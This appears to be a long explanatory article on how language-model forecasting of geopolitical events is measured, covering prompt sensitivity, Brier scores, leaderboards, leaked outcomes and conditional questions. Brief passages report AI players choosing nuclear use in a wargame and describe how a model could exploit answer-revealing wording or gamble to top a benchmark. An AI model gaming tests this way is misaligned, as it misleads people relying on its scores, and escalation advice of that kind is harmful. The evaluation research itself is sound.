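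The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. They added almost nothing on Polymarket. These results suggest that a model is more useful for an obscure border dispute that a few people have forecast than for an American election.

The prompt also affected how much the models could improve an outside forecast when combined with it. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the gain from combining the two forecasts fell by more than half. The models' forecasts had moved closer to the number in the prompt, as GPT-4.5's did on ForecastBench. Someone choosing a prompt by the models' own score would pick the one that makes them less useful in combination.

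### Doing the calculation outside the model

*LEAP* calculates its forecast from the model's descriptions of evidence instead of asking the model for a forecast. After a search, the model reads each piece of evidence without seeing the others and describes how strongly it supports or opposes each possible outcome. A fixed table turns each description into a likelihood, meaning how probable that evidence would be if the outcome were going to happen. A program then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the likelihoods with a starting probability.

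Suppose the question lists countries that might have a coup, and the forecast for one of them starts at 5%. In LEAP's table, "strong support" means that the evidence is 85% likely to appear if the coup is coming and 15% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 5.67. Ignoring some further weights and limits, one such item raises the forecast to 23% and a second raises it to 63%. If several articles repeat one report, the program keeps only one of them, so it doesn't count the same news agency story five times.

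Only 157 of the 347 tasks in the method's benchmark are forecasts, and these aren't specifically geopolitical. The others are research puzzles, such as identifying a cathedral from clues. For the tasks with listed options, the table compares each model's Brier score when it read all the evidence in one prompt with its score when it used LEAP.

| Model | One prompt | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
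| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Given the same evidence, Grok was the worst of the five models with one prompt and the best with LEAP, so its ranking in a comparison depends on what does the final calculation.

On a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the method also cut the calibration error from 18 points to 9. Without the starting probability, however, its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.269 from a single prompt. Murphy tried a similar approach, in which a model estimated the likelihoods and a formula combined them, and found it less accurate than letting the model give its own updated probability. The evidence for doing the calculation outside the model is therefore mixed.

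LEAP removes some effects of format. The model no longer chooses the final percentage, so it can't round or hedge it, and it can't overlook one article among twenty others in a long prompt. But it still answers a smaller question about each article, and the wording of those questions can influence its answers. The resulting errors partly cancel if they go in different directions, but multiply if they all go the same way. A wording that makes each of six likelihood ratios 20% too high triples the odds, which turns a 5% forecast into 14%.

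Some of the choices are also now built into the program instead of left to the model. *LEAP* has a setting for how strongly all the evidence counts. Halving or doubling it raised the average Brier score on the 60 tasks only slightly, from 0.206 to 0.217 and 0.214 respectively. But with the same answers from the model, the forecast for the country with two strong signs of a coup would be 23% at half strength, 63% at normal strength and 98% at double strength.

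These choices are at least easier to inspect than a percentage at the end of a page of reasoning, because anyone can remove one article and recalculate. In a forecast of a rugby championship, the official tournament page accounted for 36 percentage points of Georgia's 80% chance of winning. The same procedure could show which small question is most sensitive to its wording, but the published experiments vary the strength and grouping of the evidence, not the wording.

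## What forecasting scores say about a model's judgement

People who look up a model on a forecasting leaderboard usually want to know whether it has good judgement about world politics. Good judgement could mean giving accurate probabilities on questions that later resolve, giving the same opinion however the question is asked, or giving good advice, for example on whether to evacuate an embassy. A forecasting score measures only how accurate the model's probabilities were when the questions were asked in a particular way.

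### Accurate forecasts and good advice

Suppose the right probability of a military death in the Aegean example is 4%, and a model answers 4% to one wording and 7% to another. The model is unstable, yet the second answer worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.03² = 0.0009, far too little for a benchmark to detect. But if an embassy plans to send staff home when the risk passes 5%, the two wordings lead to opposite decisions.

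Large errors can also have little effect on an average score. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 gave China a 35% chance of seizing Second Thomas Shoal, a Philippine-held reef in the South China Sea, before April. Metaculus's Pros gave it 2% (Wilson, 2025, *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*). China didn't seize the reef. The difference between those forecasts would matter a lot to a shipping company, but it changes the average Brier score in a 300-question tournament by only 0.0004.

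The Brier score does have an exact link to decisions. Imagine a user who acts whenever the forecast f is above a threshold t. Acting when nothing happens costs t, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − t, which are the costs that make t the right threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − f)²/2 if the event happens,

∫ from 0 to f of t dt = f²/2 if it doesn't.

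This is half the Brier score. A model with a better Brier score therefore leads to better decisions on average for an imaginary group of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. But the embassy has a single threshold of 5%, and the model with the better score may lead it to worse decisions. Tiwari and colleagues say that their improvements concern the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of decisions.

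Advice also depends on goals, which a forecasting question leaves out. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the game gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and can't explain why an earlier study by Kenneth Payne found nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Still, a model could forecast wars equally well under both sets of instructions and give opposite advice.

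### One prompt for every model

Metaculus ranks models in FutureEval by running them all with one simple, fixed prompt. This makes the models easier to compare, but Metaculus acknowledges in its spring results that the prompt may suit some models better than others. It adds that prompts seem to matter less for stronger models. The FutureEval site presents the benchmark as a measure of "how much we can trust AIs" when they call a risk improbable. But someone who types a question into a chatbot doesn't get Metaculus's prompt, its news summary or its aggregate of five runs, so the score measures a somewhat different forecaster from the one that person is using.

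The same model can forecast better or worse depending on its reasoning setting, so its name alone doesn't identify the forecaster. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 on Metaculus's scale with a high reasoning setting and 4.6 with the standard one. That difference is larger than the gap between first and twelfth place among the 65 house bots. The higher setting scored better in all eight such pairs that Metaculus tested.

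The evidence on prompts is less consistent. GPT-4.1 had done better against the crowd's forecasts with a prompt that Wilson's program found. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this prompt did worse in live use that autumn, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt. The next spring, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the house bots, just ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at their standard settings. The margins of error overlap heavily in all these cases.

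In Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, from early 2025, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it came eighth, while Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot came 44th, second to last. Metaculus still concluded that models matter more than prompts, because its simple bots did well whenever they ran the strongest models. These findings could both hold if the choice of model explains most of the differences across the whole field, while the prompt and scaffold decide the order of two bots with similar models.

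ForecastBench provides the clearest case of a score that changes with the material in the prompt. It runs its own bare models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. *The copier line* reports median scores of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Depending on which of the two median scores they saw, readers would think the models were decent forecasters or knew almost nothing about the future.

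ForecastBench also uses only yes/no questions, and many of them have the same wording. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* breaks down an early version of the benchmark's question bank. Of 6,402 questions, 3,353 were about security and defence, but 3,220 of those came from the conflict database ACLED and used just two templates. One is the template behind the earlier question about riots in the Philippines, and the other asks whether events will rise to more than ten times their recent average. Good answers to these questions are weak evidence that a model can tell when a government will order a mobilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to update the data questions and add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

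Who wins a forecasting tournament can depend on the mix of question types. Metaculus reports that in its spring tournament, the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions but led by 3.5 on questions about quantities. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the differences between types were much larger in Q2 2025, when the bots trailed by 15 points on yes/no questions and 33 on multiple-choice ones.

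### What a large question set averages out

The arithmetic only partly supports the view that a score like this describes the model alone. Researchers who hold this view would say that a prompt raises some forecasts and lowers others, so its effects cancel over hundreds of questions. Others would say that the score always describes a model together with a prompt.

Suppose a new format moves each forecast f by an amount d, up or down at random. As shown earlier, the Brier score on a question with outcome o changes by

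d² + 2d(f − o).

The second term averages out over many questions because the direction of the shift is unrelated to the outcome. The first term is positive on every question, so it doesn't average out. Random shifts of 10 points add 0.01 to the expected score, however many questions the benchmark has.

That is a lot compared with the differences between leading models. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,499 questions about real events in late 2025. About 23% of the questions fell into groups on international security, diplomacy over the Gaza war and Iran's nuclear programme. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, a gap of 0.015. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports an improvement of the same size, from 0.117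 to 0.102, for a year of progress on ForecastBench, though with different questions and an adjustment for difficulty.

However, if a new format worsens both models' scores by 0.01, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only if the format affects one model more than the other. The shifts in this table are invented.

| Random shift in Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts | Random shift in GPT-5's forecasts | Expected gap |
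|---|---|---|
| None | None | Gemini ahead by 0.015 |
| 10 points | 10 points | Gemini ahead by 0.015 |
| 12 points | 5 points | Gemini ahead by 0.003 |
| 15 points | 5 points | GPT-5 ahead by 0.005 |

Shifts in a single direction are harder to dismiss as noise. If a format moves every forecast by d, the average score changes by d² + 2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened), and asking more questions doesn't remove either term. In Bosse and colleagues' test, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Lowering every forecast by the difference would improve a model's score by the square of that difference, which is 0.006 for a model that averages 37% and 0.016 for one that averages 42%. (This ignores forecasts too close to zero to fall that far.) Adding a line of advice about the status quo might therefore improve a model's score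 as much as switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro.

Only part of the gap between the two models seems to come from the overall level of their probabilities. Bosse and colleagues split each Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. About a third of Gemini's lead came from calibration and two thirds from better separation. A fixed adjustment to GPT-5's forecasts could remove only the calibration part. The rest is decent evidence of a real difference between the models, especially since both received the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered.

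Adding research and forecasts on related sub-questions improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 of the questions. That gain is more than half the gap between the models, although some of it may come from the extra research being two days newer.

Bosse and colleagues checked their ranking by drawing 10,000 random samples from their questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in all of them. Its lead is therefore not explained by luck in which questions were chosen, though the prompt may still have happened to favour it, because every sample draws on the same set of forecasts, all made with one prompt.

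The noise argument is weakest for geopolitics, because there are fewer questions. If the random shifts were 10 points, the second term in the first formula would typically move a score by about 0.002 with 1,499 questions. It would move the score by about 0.013 with 34 questions, the number of geopolitical ones in the newer set that Li, Li and Cong used. A gap of several hundredths between two models on a large benchmark will probably remain after a sensible rewording, but a gap of 0.015 may not, and on a few dozen questions about wars a gap that small means very little.

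### Wording sways people too

A defender of the benchmarks could call this standard unfair, since wording also affects people and nobody concludes that human forecasters lack judgement. The survey on human extinction is good evidence for this objection, because the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format changed.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) directly compared people with five open models by giving both the same altered instructions. The tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it, not forecasting. The changes included renaming the answer options, reversing their order, adding typing errors and asking for a confidence score. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task.

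Renaming or regrouping the answer options changed the answers of both people and models. Typing errors and reversed options generally affected the models more than people. But people's answers still showed a statistically significant change in eight of 18 comparisons with the original instructions, when about one would be expected by chance. Even trivial changes, such as reversing the options or asking for a confidence score, affected how offensive people found the texts. The models had between 7 and about 70 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how sensitive today's leading models are.

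Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model lacks judgement. It is also a reason to treat human scores the same way as models' scores, because the scores of Metaculus's Pros don't show how they would have done with another wording either. The Pros probably catch some misreadings, though, since they have time to read the fine print and discuss it.

Models and people differ in two practical ways. An analyst can ask a model the same question in ten wordings, each in a fresh session, and average the answers, but a person would remember being asked the first time. However, if a hundred officials rely on the same model and ask it in similar ways, they may all receive the same slanted forecast, while a hundred human advisers would make different mistakes.

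### Leaked outcomes and revealing questions

A score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to judgement. The *Pitfalls* paper explains one with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

Tests on past events can contain the same clue. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear in a set of resolved questions in 2024 only if the answer is Yes. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers like this. If a model's Brier score on such questions would otherwise average 0.20, using the clue in a tenth of the dataset improves its overall score by 0.02, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. A model can use the clue only if it recognises that the test is about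 past events, which may depend on what the prompt reveals about the date.

Questions written after the event from news reports can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. To measure the problem, researchers trained a small language model from 2021 to guess outcomes from the wording alone. It reached about 80% accuracy on questions from that dataset, but only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, where guessing would give 50%. On datasets like the one with the Detroit question, a model scores higher by reacting to wording in ways that would be errors in real use.

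Bosse and colleagues avoided this by having their system write its questions before the events happened. They still noticed that the answer was almost always No when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and a model could exploit this pattern.

Search engines can leak outcomes even when every article they return predates the event. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 mostly returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special link to the region until Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. The search engine probably used later data to rank the old pages.

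The prompt may also affect how much information from training appears in a model's answers. GPT-4o, whose training officially ended in October 2023, first answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the system prompt gave its training cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct day and place. This may have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting. If it wasn't, two researchers using different prompts could get different amounts of leakage from the same model on the same question.

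Finally, a forecaster can reach a high rank by gambling. Suppose the outcomes of many questions depend on whether one war breaks out, which has a 50% chance. A gambler answers every question as if the war were certain, while an honest forecaster allows for both possibilities. The *Pitfalls* paper gives a similar example with coins that land on one side two thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. A forecaster who bets on the right side averages a log score of −0.64 per toss, one who bets on the wrong side averages −0.87, and one who honestly answers 50% averages −0.69. The honest forecaster has the best expected score before the tosses, but after enough of them one of the gamblers will almost certainly rank first. It isn't clear whether language models gamble like this, but the possibility is a good reason to test the top entry again on questions from a different period.

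### Models as judges of policies and forecasts

Governments may want models to evaluate policies as well as predict events. An important part of evaluating a policy is forecasting its effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models read the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and forecast how large the effects would be. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. None of the models could search the web.

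On the 862 questions from papers released since May, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in standard deviations of each outcome. Forecasting no effect every time gave 0.040, and using the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035. Four other recent models scored between 0.0226 and 0.0235, so choosing among these five models mattered much less than using one of them instead of a simple baseline. The older GPT-5.1 did clearly worse, at 0.030. Forecasts tended to be better when the study's plan was longer, which may mean that more detail in the prompt helps.

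These forecasts are unusually useful for policy because they predict the results of randomised experiments, which show what an intervention causes. But they can't settle whether a policy is worth its cost, which depends on what the government values. In Chupilkin's experiments, ratings of dull international policies changed with the country backing them, and no outcome could show which rating was right. It is safer to ask a model how much a policy will change something measurable, and to let people decide how much they want that change.

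Researchers also use models to judge forecasts, with mixed results. In the AIA Forecaster study, a model that tried to choose the best of ten forecasts did slightly worse than a single run. Bosse and colleagues instead used models to decide which events had happened. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the decisions and found two wrong. Two more questions should have been thrown out because the required data weren't available. The Gemini agents never threw out a question, and tended to accept the first search results they found.

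Even a few wrong outcomes can matter, because they hurt confident forecasts most. If a share η of outcomes are wrong at random, an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score rises by

η(1 − 2p)(1 − 2f).

If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly (η = 2%), a forecaster who correctly gives 5% to each of many possible coups has a Brier score 0.016 worse on average, while the score of one who answers 50% doesn't change. The *Pitfalls* paper shows that under the log score such mistakes can reward avoiding extreme answers. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best lower limit on forecasts is 2η/(1 + 2η), or 3.8% when η is 2%. A developer who tunes a model to such a benchmark would teach it to report a 1% risk of invasion as nearly 4%.

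### Conditional questions and questions that never resolve

Many of the questions that matter most to governments can't be scored against an outcome. Sometimes this happens by accident, as with the 30 of 327 questions that had to be thrown out of Metaculus's spring tournament. Other questions are about the distant future, or about what would have happened if a government had acted differently. For these, researchers can check only whether a model's answers are consistent, which doesn't show that they are right.

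A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 30% chance if Europe imposes sanctions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If Europe imposes them, only the first forecast is scored. A second model that answered 30% and 40% would get the same score, even though sanctions raise the chance of a ceasefire in the first model's forecasts and lower it in the second's. A government considering sanctions wants to know the difference between the two forecasts, but that difference can't be scored because only one of the conditions can be met.

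According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters. A new test should be ready in a few months. Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions to future work.

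Even perfect conditional forecasts can give bad advice. Suppose half of all wars are escalating and half are stalemated (all the numbers here are invented). Governments impose sanctions in 80% of the escalating wars and 20% of the stalemated ones. Without sanctions, the chance of a ceasefire is 10% in an escalating war and 40% in a stalemated one, and sanctions add five points in both. The correct conditional forecasts are then

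with sanctions: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% = 21%,

without sanctions: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%.

Suppose sanctions make a ceasefire more likely in every war, but governments mostly impose them in wars that are so hard to end that ceasefires are still less common where there are sanctions. A model that knows only whether there are sanctions should then forecast fewer ceasefires with them. It could get an excellent score and still lead a government to conclude, wrongly, that sanctions make ceasefires less likely.

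Asking separately about escalating and stalemated wars solves the problem in this example. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar with more variables. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but feasible for a model. However, the effect of a policy is then a small difference between two forecasts, and errors caused by the question's format can easily be larger. If each forecast has an independent error of 8 points, their difference has an error of about 11, more than twice the true effect of sanctions in the example. Using the same wording for both forecasts should cancel any bias they share.

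The Forecasting Research Institute is using FreeCiv, the strategy game from the section on question types, to test causal forecasts directly. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which is impossible with a real war. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to real governments, but researchers can at least use the game to check whether a model confuses what follows a decision with what the decision causes.

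### A test that reports the spread

For ordinary questions that do resolve, a benchmark could measure accuracy and stability together. It could follow the study proposed in the section on differences between models, with the same news summary for every model and a fresh session for every run, but it would also score the forecasts. The steps would be:

1. Write the resolution criteria, deadline and source for each question before the event.
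2. Ask each question in five wordings, including one about the event not happening, and in two answer formats, with three runs of each combination. Have someone else confirm that the wordings all depend on the same outcome, and fix the rule for converting answers in advance.
3. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each format. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 50%, which mixes a failure to answer with a bad forecast.
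4. Have people check disputed outcomes, then publish the Brier and log scores for every format along with the average.

With 300 questions, this takes 9,000 answers per model. Metaculus could start more cheaply, because its house bots already run one prompt five times on each question, and running five wordings once each would cost about the same. It would then need repeated runs on only a small sample of questions to separate the effect of wording from ordinary sampling variation.

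The spread can be expressed in the same units as the Brier score, because the average Brier score over all formats equals the score of the averaged forecast plus the average squared spread of the forecasts (by the averaging formula in the previous section). The table shows possible results for two models, again with invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score over ten formats | 0.150 | 0.150 |
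| Best and worst format | 0.146 and 0.155 | 0.136 and 0.171 |
| Typical spread of forecasts for one event | 4.5 points | 11 points |
| Brier score after averaging the ten forecasts | 0.148 | 0.138 |

A leaderboard with a single prompt could put either model first. An analyst who can ask each question in ten ways and average the answers should choose model B. A foreign ministry whose staff each type in their own question would do better with model A. Its individual forecasts are as accurate on average as model B's, and two officials who ask about the same war will get similar answers.
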